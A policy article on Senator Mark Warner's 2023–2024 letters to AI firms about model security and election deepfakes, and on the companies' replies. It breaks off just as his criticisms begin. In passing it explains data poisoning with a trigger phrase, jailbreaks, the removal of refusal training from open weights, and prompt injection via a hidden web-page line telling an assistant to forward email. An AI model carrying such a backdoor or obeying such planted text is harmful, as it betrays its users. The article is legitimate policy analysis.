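# Senator Mark Warner's letters to AI companies on security, misuse and election deepfakes

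## Who Warner is and what he asked AI companies in 2023

Mark Warner is a Democratic US senator from Virginia who has written a series of public letters to AI developers and online platforms since April 2023. He asks how the companies secure their models and prevent misuse and, since 2024, what they do about election deepfakes. Deepfakes are audio, images or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Warner chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees US intelligence agencies, when he sent the 2023 and 2024 letters. By the time of the 2026 letters he was its vice chairman, according to his office's release *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). He won a fourth term in November 2026 by nearly 23 points, according to Virginia Scope's *Warner does not commit to Schumer as Democratic leader*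 (2026), and his party won the Senate majority, which puts him in line to chair the committee again.

Warner came to politics from the technology business. In the 1980s and 1990s he invested in mobile-phone companies and co-founded a venture capital firm, Columbia Capital. He was governor of Virginia from 2002 to 2006 and entered the Senate in 2009.

A senator's letter has no legal force, so a company can ignore all or part of it without legal penalty. A subpoena orders its recipient to testify or hand over documents, and refusal can lead to a contempt prosecution or a civil suit. But the power to issue one belongs to Warner's committee, and he signed his 2023 letters to the companies only as a senator. Companies usually answer such letters anyway. Warner helps write the laws that may bind them, and as a chairman he can invite their executives to a hearing. He also gives his letters to the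 press, so a company that ignores one risks headlines about it. Replying is also an easy way for a company to influence what a legislator thinks the problem is.

### The letters of April 26, 2023

Five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Warner wrote to the chief executives of ten companies and gave them until May 26 to answer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft built or sold large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Stability AI and Midjourney made image generators. Scale AI prepared training data for other developers, Percipient.ai sold image-analysis software to national-security agencies, and Apple had no chatbot of its own on the market. All ten received the same text, which is in the release from Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Prioritize Security and Prevent Malicious Misuse* (2023). CyberScoop's *AI firms should put security at the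 center of their work* reported that Warner's staff had AI write most of that release.

Warner's (2023) main argument was that companies pay more for security, and get less of it, when they leave it until late in a product's development. He wanted "security-by-design", in which engineers work out what an attacker might do and build the defences while they are still designing the product. The idea comes from ordinary software. In footnotes, he cited a 2010 paper on software assurance by Maurice Dawson and colleagues, and principles that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and foreign partners had published thirteen days earlier. He added, probably with social media in mind, that over the previous five years the speed and excitement around new technologies had often hidden their creators' failure to anticipate harm.

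If anything, the argument is stronger for AI than for the software it was first made about. A programmer can find and patch a faulty line of code, but a fault a model has learned from its training data is somewhere among billions of numbers, and removing it may require retraining the model.

Warner named three risks specific to AI. One was the data supply chain, meaning the origin, quality and accuracy of the data that go into a model. Developers of language models gather text from much of the public web, and nobody can vouch for every page. This leaves models open to the second risk, data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data to make the resulting model misbehave. For instance, an attacker might plant pages that pair a rare phrase with a false answer, and the model would behave normally until a user typed the phrase. The third risk was adversarial examples, which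 are inputs designed to make a model err without any change to the model itself. An image classifier might mislabel a photograph because of alterations too slight for a person to notice. Warner's footnote on this point cited Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio of Google, who printed such images, photographed the prints with a phone and found that many still fooled the classifier.

Warner concluded from all three risks that developers need secure, good-quality data. This conclusion fits supply chain and data poisoning risks well, but it fits adversarial examples less well because they also work against models trained on clean data. He also warned that companies were building the leading models into larger systems, often without mapping what depended on what, so a successful attack on one model could do damage in products well beyond it.

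He then turned to misuse, writing that in the previous six months researchers had repeatedly used clever and "often foreseeable" prompts to get round the rules of well-known models. His examples were malware, phishing messages (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), disinformation and harmful information. His evidence was uneven. For malware he cited a recent and concrete source, a February 2023 report on a paid service that bypassed ChatGPT's restrictions, but for phishing he cited a *Wired* article from August 2021, well outside the six months. CyberScoop judged at the time that cybersecurity risks from AI had so far been largely hypothetical, though it noted that the companies' own security had already failed in places, as when LLaMA, Meta's language model, leaked online in March.

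Warner wrote that, beyond what industry might promise, "some level of regulation is necessary in this field". He did not say what the rules should contain.

The sixteen questions at the end fall into the following groups.

| Subject | Question numbers | What Warner wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| General approach | 1 | The company's overall security strategy |
| Outside access and monitoring | 2, 8 | What limits third parties face, how the company detects forbidden uses, and how it keeps intruders out of its models |
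| Testing | 3 | Whether the company takes part in third-party testing and validation of its systems |
| Documentation | 4, 5 | What customers learn about the training data and the model, and which documentation standards the company uses |
| Prompt injection | 6 | How the company cleans inputs to block such attacks |
| Breaches and notification | 7, 9, 11 | How the company detects breaches, plans for them and alerts customers, and how it handled past incidents |
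| Privacy | 10 | How the company protects sensitive and personal information |
| Standards | 12, 13, 14 | Which security standards the company follows or helps to write, and how it keeps up with new risks |
| Bias and misuse | 15 | What the company does about algorithmic bias and malicious use |
| Advice to policymakers | 16 | Which security problems unique to AI need their attention |

Most of these questions call for a description, but a few could be answered with just yes or no, such as those on third-party testing and on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Warner didn't ask for figures or internal documents. A company could have answered much of the list from its website, though two questions would have been harder to answer that way.

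Question 6 concerned prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. For example, a web page might contain a hidden line telling an AI assistant to forward the reader's email to a stranger, and an assistant asked to summarise the page might do so. Warner asked what "input sanitization" the companies used so that their systems would not be susceptible. The term comes from older software, which can keep what a user types separate from the commands a database runs. A language model receives instructions and data as one run of text, so filters can catch many attacks but can't rule them all out. A full answer would have corrected the assumption that they could. It would also have listed the channels through which outside text reaches the model, such as web pages and uploaded files, and the filters on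 each, along with what the model can do without a person's approval and what share of test attacks still succeeded.

Question 9 asked about the company's defences, its plan for an incident, and how it would alert those who had built its model into their own products. A full answer would specify who declares an incident and which events count as one. Those events would surely include the discovery of poisoned training data and theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. The answer would also cover how many hours the company has to notify customers, what they can then do, such as switch to an earlier version, and when the company last rehearsed the plan. A neighbouring question asked about past incidents, and for Meta the obvious one was the LLaMA leak.

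It is not known whether any company answered at this level. Several recipients did not immediately respond when CyberScoop asked for comment. Anthropic thanked the senator and said that it intended to respond in "due course". Web searches turn up no published reply from any of the ten companies, before or after the May 26 deadline. This is not evidence that they refused, since companies often answer Congress privately and Warner had not asked them to publish their replies. But outsiders cannot tell who answered, which questions companies evaded or whether a reply changed any company's practice. They can therefore judge the April letters only by what Warner asked and what the companies later did in public.

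The one trace of private contact is in a July letter to President Biden, reproduced by Sen. Mark Warner's office in *Warner Calls on Biden Administration to Remain Engaged in AI Regulation* (2023). Warner wrote that leading AI vendors had confided that they would not know how best to report malicious activity. He meant suspected break-ins to their networks, foreign attempts to make malware with their tools, and foreign efforts to generate content that would mislead or intimidate voters. He wrote that those conversations had prompted a provision in the annual intelligence bill, which his committee advanced in June. The provision would direct the president to set up a strategy for working with AI vendors, their commercial customers and independent researchers on security risks. The vendors' admission is relevant to question 16, but Warner did not say whether the conversations had anything to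 do with his April letters.

### The July 2023 commitments

On July 21, 2023 the Biden White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made a set of voluntary promises. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight of them:

1. to have people inside and outside the company attack its models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming;
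2. to share information about risks with other companies and with governments;
3. to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders;
4. to reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. to develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated audio and images;
6. to publish reports on what models can and cannot do;
7. to prioritise research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
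8. to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where the promises mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any yet released, so on the day of the announcement they covered none of the models that the public was using. The text named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as the existing frontier. Tim Fist, in a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), concluded that the commitments left out any system no more capable than GPT-4.

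Within hours, Warner welcomed the commitments as "just the beginning" in his office's statement on the White House action (2023). Three days later, in his letter to Biden, he asked the administration to extend the commitments to less capable models, seek further promises aimed at consumers and adopt the strategy in the intelligence bill.

In his August letters, Warner wrote that he had asked companies in April to map their systems' dependencies fully, put more money and staff into internal security, and document their models and data better. He said the July promises "memorialize" many of the commitments he had sought. That is a generous reading of the April letters. Warner asked about documentation in questions 4 and 5, but he mentioned mapping dependencies only in a remark about the industry and did not request more money or staff. He mostly asked companies to describe their practices.

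Some of the eight promises still cover the same subjects as Warner's questions. Red-teaming matches his question on testing, and the protection of model weights matches his question on unauthorised access. Other questions have no counterpart. None of the promises obliges a company to tell customers about the data behind a model or to warn them after a breach, and none mentions prompt injection by name.

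### The letters of August 16, 2023

Warner sent his next general round of letters to thirteen companies, which he divided by whether they had joined the July 2023 commitments, according to his office's release, *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Ramp Up Safety & Security Measures* (2023). Percipient.ai was the only April recipient that did not get a letter this time. Amazon, Inflection AI, the data and AI software firm Databricks and the French developer Mistral AI were new recipients.

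Warner (2023) made two requests of the seven signatories and asked them no questions. He wanted them to extend every promise they made in July to their less capable models, which he thought could be misused most often, partly because more people use them. He also complained that the companies seemed reluctant to cover models they had already released as open source. Three days before the White House announcement, Meta had published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download.

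His other request was for a set of "lightweight" promises directed at consumers, since the July ones mostly concerned developers and researchers. Companies should adopt development practices, licence terms and monitoring after release that would prevent a few highly sensitive misuses:

- sexual images of people made without their consent, including child sexual abuse material;
- social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour to decide how to treat them;
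- real-time facial recognition where no existing legal protection or due-process safeguard governs it;
- proliferation, by which he meant help with malicious cyber activity or with making biological or chemical agents.

The two requests are hard to reconcile for open source models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut off a customer who breaks the licence. Once it releases the weights, it can no longer see what users do or take the model back. It can then rely only on safeguards built in during development, such as keeping certain images out of the training data or training the model to refuse, and users who have the weights can often undo the refusal training. Warner did not address this difficulty, and it is optimistic to call the measures needed to prevent these misuses "lightweight".

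Warner asked the other six companies (Apple, Databricks, Midjourney, Mistral AI, Scale AI and Stability AI) five questions: whether they were in talks with the administration about joining the commitments, whether they were already doing some or all of what the commitments described, whether they would promise to if not, whether they would also commit to preventing the sensitive misuses on his list, and which promises were missing. These questions are easier to answer than the sixteen he asked in April. It is also easier to hold a company to its answers, because a "yes" to the third or fourth would have been a commitment. Warner set no deadline in any of the thirteen letters, and searches turn up no published reply to them either. In every letter he repeated that responsibility ultimately lay with Congress.

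Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Nextgov in *Lawmaker pushes AI companies for more safety and security commitments* (2023) that voluntary commitments help if they shift the industry's culture. He thought they also had to cover civil rights and access to vital services, and to apply beyond a few famous companies to anyone whose systems affect people's lives. Warner went some way towards this by addressing social scoring and facial recognition, but nearly all his recipients were still the famous companies.

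The same month, Warner wrote two narrower sets of letters. On August 8, he asked Google twelve questions about hospital trials of its medical chatbot, including whether patients knew it was being used and could opt out (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner Urges Google to Protect Patients and Ensure Ethical Deployment*, 2023). On August 10, he asked OpenAI, Google and Snap for written plans to stop their chatbots from giving advice that promotes eating disorders (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner Presses AI Companies to Stop Promoting Eating Disorders*, 2023).

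Three of the six companies outside the commitments later joined. Scale AI and Stability AI were among eight that signed on September 12, 2023, less than four weeks after Warner wrote, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple followed in July 2024. The timing is weak evidence that they joined because of the letters. The other six companies that signed in September had received no such letter from Warner, so the White House was evidently recruiting companies independently, and his first question to the holdouts assumed that talks might already be under way. Databricks, Midjourney and Mistral AI received the same five questions and did not join.

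The September signatories also did not accept the wider scope Warner had asked for. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for the new round, applied its model-specific promises only to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. This lowered the bar for smaller developers, whose next models no longer had to be more powerful than GPT-4 to be covered. The promises still did not cover models already on the market or weaker ones released later.

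The best public evidence of what the signatories then did is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all sixteen on 30 yes-or-no indicators using what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero, including Apple, Meta, Scale AI and Stability AI. Warner had asked all four in April 2023 how they kept intruders out of their models. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public documentation; the company may have good protections that it doesn't describe for security reasons. The White House had set up no way to check compliance, so if any company had published an answer to Warner's question 8, the public would have learned more about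 the security of its model weights from that answer than from the commitments.

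## The May 2024 letters to companies that signed the Munich election accord

At the Munich Security Conference on February 16, 2024, technology companies voluntarily pledged to counter deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Three months later, Warner wrote to ask them what they had done to keep that pledge.

### The New Hampshire robocall

The companies signed the accord less than four weeks after a deepfake of President Biden's voice reached voters in New Hampshire. On January 21, two days before the state's presidential primary, a calling firm placed 9,581 automated calls in which a voice like Biden's told people to "save your vote for the November election". According to the Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), political consultant Steve Kramer wrote the script, and an acquaintance made the recording for $150 with software from the voice-cloning company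 ElevenLabs. Kramer had the calls display the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

Regulators and prosecutors had trouble penalising Kramer for the deepfake itself. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined him $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, which is an offence whatever the caller says. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers had argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary, as Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. Kramer has refused to pay either the fine or the $22,500 that a federal court ordered in November 2025 that he pay three voters, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

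On February 8, 2024, the FCC confirmed that existing limits on robocalls with artificial voices cover voices made with AI. The ruling did not cover deepfake audio on social media or in campaign advertisements, where often only the companies' own rules applied.

### What the companies promised

Twenty companies signed in Munich, according to the joint press release that Truepic (2024) published. Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, ElevenLabs, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI developed AI models. LinkedIn, Snap, TikTok and X ran social platforms, as did Google and Meta. The others were the chip designer Arm, the security firms McAfee and Trend Micro, and two smaller companies, Nota and Truepic. Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp and TrueMedia had joined by the time Warner wrote in May. Zefr joined later and brought the total to 27, the number on the Munich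 Security Conference's page about the accord. Midjourney did not sign, and it had also stayed out of the July 2023 commitments.

The text on the AI Elections Accord's website, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), contains eight commitments:

1. to develop technology that reduces the risks, and to work towards attaching machine-readable marks to realistic AI-generated audio, video and images;
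2. to assess their models for the risk of deceptive election content;
3. to seek to detect such content on their platforms;
4. to seek to "appropriately address" what they detect, for instance by labelling it;
5. to share good practice with one another and explore ways to share tools and technical signals;
6. to tell the public how they deal with such content;
7. to keep talking to civil society organisations, academics and other experts;
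8. to support efforts to make the public more aware of the problem.

The accord applies to convincing fakes of candidates, election officials and other important figures in an election, and to false information about when, where and how to vote. It does not cover AI-generated text, or models meant for research or mainly for business customers. Its commitments ran only "through 2024".

The phrase "reasonable precautions" comes from the first of seven goals that precede the accord's commitments. That goal is "researching, investing in, and/or deploying" such precautions against the generation of deceptive content, so a company could meet it with research alone. The accord doesn't define "reasonable". It also doesn't require a voice-cloning service to take precautions such as checking that the speaker has consented, blocking candidates' voices or verifying customers' identities.

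*Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024) noted that the companies also did not promise to ban or remove deepfakes. O'Brien and Swenson thought the accord's vagueness had probably helped attract such a varied group, which included X, whose owner Elon Musk had sharply cut its moderation teams. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told them the accord was not meant to put a "straitjacket" on anyone.

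The Brennan Center (2024), a think tank that works on elections, called the commitments "entirely unenforceable". Companies did not have to report their progress, and outsiders had no benchmarks for measuring it. The center wanted monthly reports with staff numbers, budgets, risk assessment results and the amount of content removed. A company could have met the sixth commitment without publishing any of that, since the accord lists publishing a policy as one example of transparency.

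### Reactions in Congress

Warner supported the accord from the start, saying at the launch that he had heard a willingness to act on provenance and watermarking (Munich Security Conference, 2024). The same day, he and Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, issued a statement calling the accord "a constructive step forward" and promising to "hold the industry accountable" (Warner and Graham, 2024, *Statement of U.S. Sens. Mark R. Warner and Lindsey Graham*). They asked the companies to put the accord's principles into practice and mentioned "potential new rules", without saying what the rules might be.

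Other Democrats were more direct about the limits of a voluntary pledge. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who had introduced a bipartisan labelling bill the year before, welcomed the accord but wanted a law requiring labels on all AI-generated content, according to Nextgov's *Tech companies vow to fight deepfake election content* (2024). Representative Yvette Clarke of New York said the accord lacked "meaningful, enforceable safeguards".

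By May, Warner was impatient too. He told reporters at a security conference in San Francisco that it was time for the companies to "show us the beef", CyberScoop reported in *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024).

### The letters of May 14, 2024

Warner wrote to the 26 companies that had signed the accord by then and gave them ten days to answer, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's release, *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024). The Intelligence Committee was due to publicly question federal officials about election threats the next day. In the letters, Warner (2024) described the commitments as "high-level" but said they gave a clear roadmap, and wrote that he would judge the accord by how well the companies' measures worked and how long they lasted.

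He asked nine questions. The last four open with a qualifier limiting them to companies that offer social media or generative AI.

| Question | Subject | Accord commitment it tests | Companies it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Content credentials, downstream licences and labels | 1 and 4 | AI developers; platforms for the part on labels |
| 2 | Public education | 8 | All |
| 3 | Help for independent media and civil society | 7 and 8 | All |
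| 4 | Contact with candidates and election officials | 7, loosely | All |
| 5 | Widely available detection tools | 1, 5 and 8 | All, but mainly AI developers and security firms |
| 6 | Platforms' own classifiers | 3 and 5 | Platforms |
| 7 | Reporting routes for victims of impersonation on platforms | 3 | Platforms |
| 8 | Reporting routes for victims at AI vendors | None directly | AI developers |
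| 9 | Information sharing and a common database | 5 | Platforms |

These questions were harder to deflect than most of those from April 2023, because each company had just publicly promised to work on nearly all of these subjects. But the same questions did not suit every company. Arm designs processors and NetApp sells data storage, so neither had much to say about labels or victims of impersonation.

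Warner's most surprising omission was the accord's second commitment. He did not ask whether the companies had assessed their models for election misuse, or what they had found.

### Question 1 and content credentials

Warner first asked what each company did to attach content credentials and other marks of origin to media made with its products. Content credentials are signed data attached to a media file that record where the file came from and how it was edited. The standard belongs to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and by January 2025 seven signatories of the accord sat on its steering committee.

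According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a tool that supports the standard records that a file is new and that AI generated it, along with details such as the tool and the time. It then signs this record cryptographically and embeds it in the file. The signature depends on both the record and the content, so it no longer matches if someone alters either. Anyone can check the signature with free software, which also shows whether the signer is on C2PA's list of trusted signers.

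A valid credential shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. The US National Security Agency and its allied counterparts stress in *Content Credentials* (2025) that it doesn't show that the content is true.

Credentials often disappear because they are stored in the file alongside the picture. A screenshot copies only the picture, and re-exporting the file from another program can also drop the credentials. Social platforms also remove them when processing uploads. In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried credentials and posted it to eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials, and only YouTube told users that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to see (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025).

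Other files never have credentials. The Post found that the version of Sora for software developers attached none. In March 2026 the publication Indicator found that Meta, which helps to run C2PA, did not seem to be adding credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai tool. Someone who runs an open image model on their own computer can leave them out. Platforms may also fail to read credentials that survive. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Pinterest recognised OpenAI's credentials but missed Google's.

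For these reasons, a missing credential is very weak evidence that content is fake. C2PA advises caution with any content that lacks one, while the NSA warns that a missing credential should not automatically make media less trustworthy. The NSA's advice is better for elections, at least for now, because a voter's genuine phone video of a candidate will usually have no credential either.

C2PA addresses this by adding two backups. One is an invisible watermark in the content, which can survive a screenshot and lead back to the lost record. The other is a fingerprint, a number computed from the pixels or sound and stored elsewhere, which software can recompute later to look for a match. But attackers can sometimes remove or fake a watermark, and fingerprint matches are only probable. The accord acknowledged that no combination of such methods could fully solve the problem.

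In the second part of question 1, Warner asked whether developers' licence terms required other companies to attach credentials when using their AI models. Many people use a model through another company's app, and that company may not attach them. The question was shrewd because the accord excluded models meant mainly for business customers, and the developer version of Sora later showed how much can depend on licence terms.

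The third part asked whether companies that distribute other people's content label it when their own classifiers or credible outside reports indicate that it is machine-generated or machine-altered. Checking for these signals could help platforms label some of the fakes that arrive without credentials. Platforms still miss many fakes that should be easy to catch. Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, but labelled only 67% of what it posted there. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

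### Education, media and campaigns

In question 2, Warner asked about public education in countries holding elections that year, including its "engagement rate", the only figure he requested. This was sensible, because the eighth commitment does not depend on how many people a campaign reaches. In question 3, he asked what the companies had given independent media and civil society groups to help them verify media, produce authenticated media of their own and educate the public.

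In Question 4, Warner asked whether the companies had worked with candidates and election officials to anticipate misuse and to use content credentials in the candidates' and officials' own messages. The accord describes both groups as targets of deepfakes but does not name them among the people companies promised to consult. If a campaign attaches credentials to all its genuine videos, a fake without them is less believable. Tammy Patrick of the National Association of Election Officials told CyberScoop that most election officials lacked the time or skills to fight deepfakes themselves.

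### Detection, reporting and a common database

In question 5, Warner asked whether companies had worked on widely available tools to identify and track AI-generated media. A forger can use a public detector to test a fake and adjust it until it passes, but if companies keep their detectors to themselves, journalists and election officials have to rely on weaker tools. When The Post ran its test, OpenAI kept its detector for Sora's invisible marks for internal use. Chatbots are a poor substitute, since most of those the Brennan Center tested in 2026 could not identify AI-generated media, even media they had made themselves (Ahmed 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

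In question 6, Warner asked platforms about their internal classifiers (models trained to detect AI-generated content) and how much these depended on help from AI vendors. A platform can read a vendor's watermark only if the vendor explains how, so the answers would have shown whether companies were cooperating as they had promised.

Question 7 asked how victims of impersonation could report it to platforms, and question 8 asked how they could report it to the AI vendors whose models might have made the fake. The accord mentions public reporting only for platforms. The New Hampshire robocall shows why Warner was right to ask vendors as well. It went out by phone, so no social platform could have labelled or removed it, and content credentials would not have reached the people who answered. Among the companies that later signed the accord, only ElevenLabs could have blocked the recording or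 traced the account behind it.

In question 9, Warner asked how platforms shared information about malicious AI-generated content and whether each would join a common database of content that breaks their rules. Joining the database was the only new promise he requested, and it went further than the accord, in which companies agreed only to explore ways of sharing signals. A platform that identified a deepfake could use such a database to share the deepfake's fingerprint, and the others could then find copies without investigating each one.

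### Why Warner included other kinds of abuse

In question 9, Warner listed intimate images made without consent and online harassment alongside election disinformation. Earlier in the letter, he wrote that many of the election measures would be "vital" against those abuses and against child sexual abuse material. He had asked for promises on sexual images in August 2023, and the accord gave him another way to raise the issue. The same image generator can produce a fake of a candidate or a classmate, and the same reporting channel or database can help both victims. Because the measures could also address these other abuses, the companies had a reason to keep them after the accord's commitments ran out in 2024.

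The argument is strongest for the database. Platforms already used shared fingerprints to find known child sexual abuse material, so the method was familiar. Election content is harder to handle this way because a clip that deceives in one post may be satire or news reporting in another. The argument is weaker for content credentials and labels. A label can stop a fake speech from deceiving voters, but a sexual image harms the person in it even when every viewer knows it is fake. Those victims need companies to prevent such images or take them down, and the accord did not commit companies to do either.

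## What the companies replied in 2024 and how Warner judged it

On August 7, 2024, ninety days before the presidential election, Warner published the companies' answers to his May letters online. He had not done this with any replies to his 2023 letters. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024) lists twenty companies that replied and four that did not: Gen, Inflection AI, NetApp and Nota. An early version listed nineteen replies. Barnabi's *Warner disappointed with tech companies over AI misuse in election* counted ElevenLabs among the companies that had not replied, and the file name of ElevenLabs' letter is dated August 8. Apparently at least one company replied only after Warner had publicly named it.

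GitHub and LinkedIn received letters but appear on neither list. Microsoft owns both, and its reply mentions a GitHub rule against projects that produce disinformation or sexual images made without consent. Warner's office probably counted LinkedIn under Microsoft too, since Washington Technology's *Major tech companies pledge efforts to monitor AI-based content* (2024) put the number of letters at 24, not 26.

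Warner's ten-day deadline was May 24. Anthropic's letter is dated that day, and OpenAI, Google, X and Meta replied between May 29 and June 11.

### Google's reply, question by question

Google's reply is the easiest to check because Isakowitz (2024), the company's head of government affairs for the US and Canada, reprinted all nine questions and answered beneath them.

| Question | What Google offered | What it left unanswered |
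|---|---|---|
| 1. Marks of origin, licence terms, labels | Invisible SynthID watermarks on AI images, newly extended to text and video; YouTube labels when creators disclose AI use | Whether licences make other companies mark content; whether YouTube labels what its own classifiers catch |
| 2. Public education | Election information on YouTube, shown over 4 billion times in 2020 and 2 billion in 2022 | The engagement rate in 2024 |
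| 3. Media and civil society | €25 million for a European media literacy fund, which had paid for 70 projects; support for fact-checkers in India | Help with producing authenticated media |
| 4. Candidates and election officials | Account security, including 150,000 free security keys for people at high risk | Misuse of Google's AI products; content credentials for campaigns |
| 5. Public detection tools | A reference to answer 1 | Whether outsiders can check for Google's watermarks |
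| 6. Platforms' classifiers | A reference to answer 1 | How far they depend on AI vendors |
| 7. Reporting to platforms | A YouTube process for removing AI content that looks or sounds like the person complaining | Whether public figures have a separate route |
| 8. Reporting to AI vendors | Feedback buttons in Gemini and Search Labs; a legal removals form | A dedicated route for victims of impersonation |
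| 9. Information sharing and a common database | Membership of four industry bodies, including C2PA | The current state of sharing; a yes or no on the database |

Google gave its fullest answers where it already had a programme to describe. The 2020 and 2022 figures measure how often YouTube displayed information, not how often people engaged with it, and they predate the tools Warner asked about. Answer 4 is mostly about hacking. A security key can keep an intruder out of a candidate's email, but it doesn't protect against a fake of the candidate's voice. In answer 9, Isakowitz referred back to a passage on C2PA in answer 1, but answer 1 contains no such passage.

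Answer 7 is the strongest. Isakowitz explained what YouTube considers when someone asks it to remove a fake of them, including whether the person is identifiable, whether the video is realistic and whether it is satire. Answer 8 is much weaker because someone whose likeness was faked with Gemini may never have used it, and can't press a feedback button in another person's conversation.

### Meta, OpenAI and X

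Meta also answered question by question and gave the largest figures. Meta (2024) wrote that it had around 40,000 people working on safety and security and had invested more than $20 billion in the area since 2016. Neither figure is specific to elections or AI, so readers can infer little from them about what Meta spent on deepfakes.

Meta acknowledged a large gap in its labelling. It could detect many AI images from the markers that other companies' generators attached, but few audio and video tools attached any. For those formats, it would require users to disclose realistic AI content and might penalise them if they did not. This rule relies on users' honesty, and anyone trying to deceive voters has a strong reason not to disclose.

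Warner had asked whether licences for AI models required marks of origin. Meta replied that the licence for its Llama models banned deception and allowed Meta to audit users, but it mentioned no requirement to mark content. Audits are also a weak safeguard for a model that people can download and run unseen. Meta pointed to a more promising method, Stable Signature, which was still at the research stage. It builds a watermark into the image generator so that users of an open model cannot simply switch it off.

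Meta answered the question about reporting to AI vendors by pointing to its answer about reporting to platforms, which explains how to report posts, accounts and ads. That answer doesn't help the victim of a fake made with Llama and posted outside Meta's platforms, though Meta's answer 1 mentions channels for reporting breaches of Llama's rules. Meta did not say whether it would join a common database.

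OpenAI's reply, from its vice president of global affairs (Makanju, 2024), did not follow the order of Warner's questions and gave no figures for results. OpenAI had begun attaching content credentials to images from DALL·E 3 and promised them for its video generator, Sora. It was also testing a classifier to recognise DALL·E 3 images. Makanju wrote that the classifier worked well on cropped or compressed images but less well after some other alterations. It was also less reliable at telling DALL·E 3 images from those of other AI models, so a journalist could learn that an image was probably artificial but not whose tool had made it.

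OpenAI had arranged with the National Association of Secretaries of State for ChatGPT to send Americans with certain voting questions to CanIVote.org. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a fund to train groups including election authorities, journalists and older adults, but Makanju did not give its size. The only reporting route she mentioned was for customised chatbots in OpenAI's store. She did not describe one for people whose faces appeared in DALL·E images, or say whether developers who built on OpenAI's models had to keep the credentials.

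X described the least work on AI itself. Fernández (2024), its head of government affairs for the US and Canada, wrote that X was still working on a way for users to label AI content and was "exploring" detection. Most of his letter was about Community Notes, in which volunteers add context to misleading posts. X shows a note only if people who have often disagreed rate it helpful. In the first four months of 2024, X had shown more than 29,000 notes, and users had seen them over 9 billion times.

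One part of the system resembles the common database Warner wanted. When a volunteer writes a note about an image, X attaches it to other posts with the same image. About 3,500 such notes had appeared on 331,000 posts. The matching worked only within X, and only after volunteers had written and approved a note. Fernández said notes took a median of five hours early in the Israel-Hamas war, which is fast for fact-checking but slow for a fake released the day before a vote.

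### Anthropic, ElevenLabs and other AI vendors

Many of Warner's questions did not suit Anthropic because its chatbot, Claude, produced text, which the Munich accord does not cover. According to a summary by the Brennan Center, Anthropic told Warner that it banned political campaigning and lobbying with Claude, sent users with election questions to official sources and suspended serious offenders. Although Warner had not asked how companies tested their models for election misuse, Anthropic also described tests of whether Claude treated political sides evenly and would refuse to help with disinformation or voter profiling. *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024), which Anthropic published two weeks later, describes how the company combined in-depth testing by experts with large automated evaluations.

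ElevenLabs, whose software had produced the fake Biden robocall, had more relevant measures than most of the larger companies. The Brennan Center's summary lists a public classifier that detects speech made with its tools, a block on cloning the voices of active political candidates, human moderators, a web form for complaints and traceable accounts. ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* adds that the company can remove a voice, put users on probation, ban them or report them to the authorities. The company did not tell Warner how often it had taken these steps.

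Amazon and Microsoft answered questions that Google and OpenAI had left open. Amazon said its cloud terms forbid customers from removing the watermark from images made with its Titan generator. Microsoft was piloting a tool that let campaigns, election authorities and some newsrooms attach content credentials to their own media, which is almost exactly what Warner had asked about in question 4.

### Warner's assessment

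In the statement he released with the replies, Warner thanked the companies for their "thoughtful engagement" and acknowledged that many had clear rules against misuse and had red-teamed their models. But he also made four criticisms, and the replies support some better than others.

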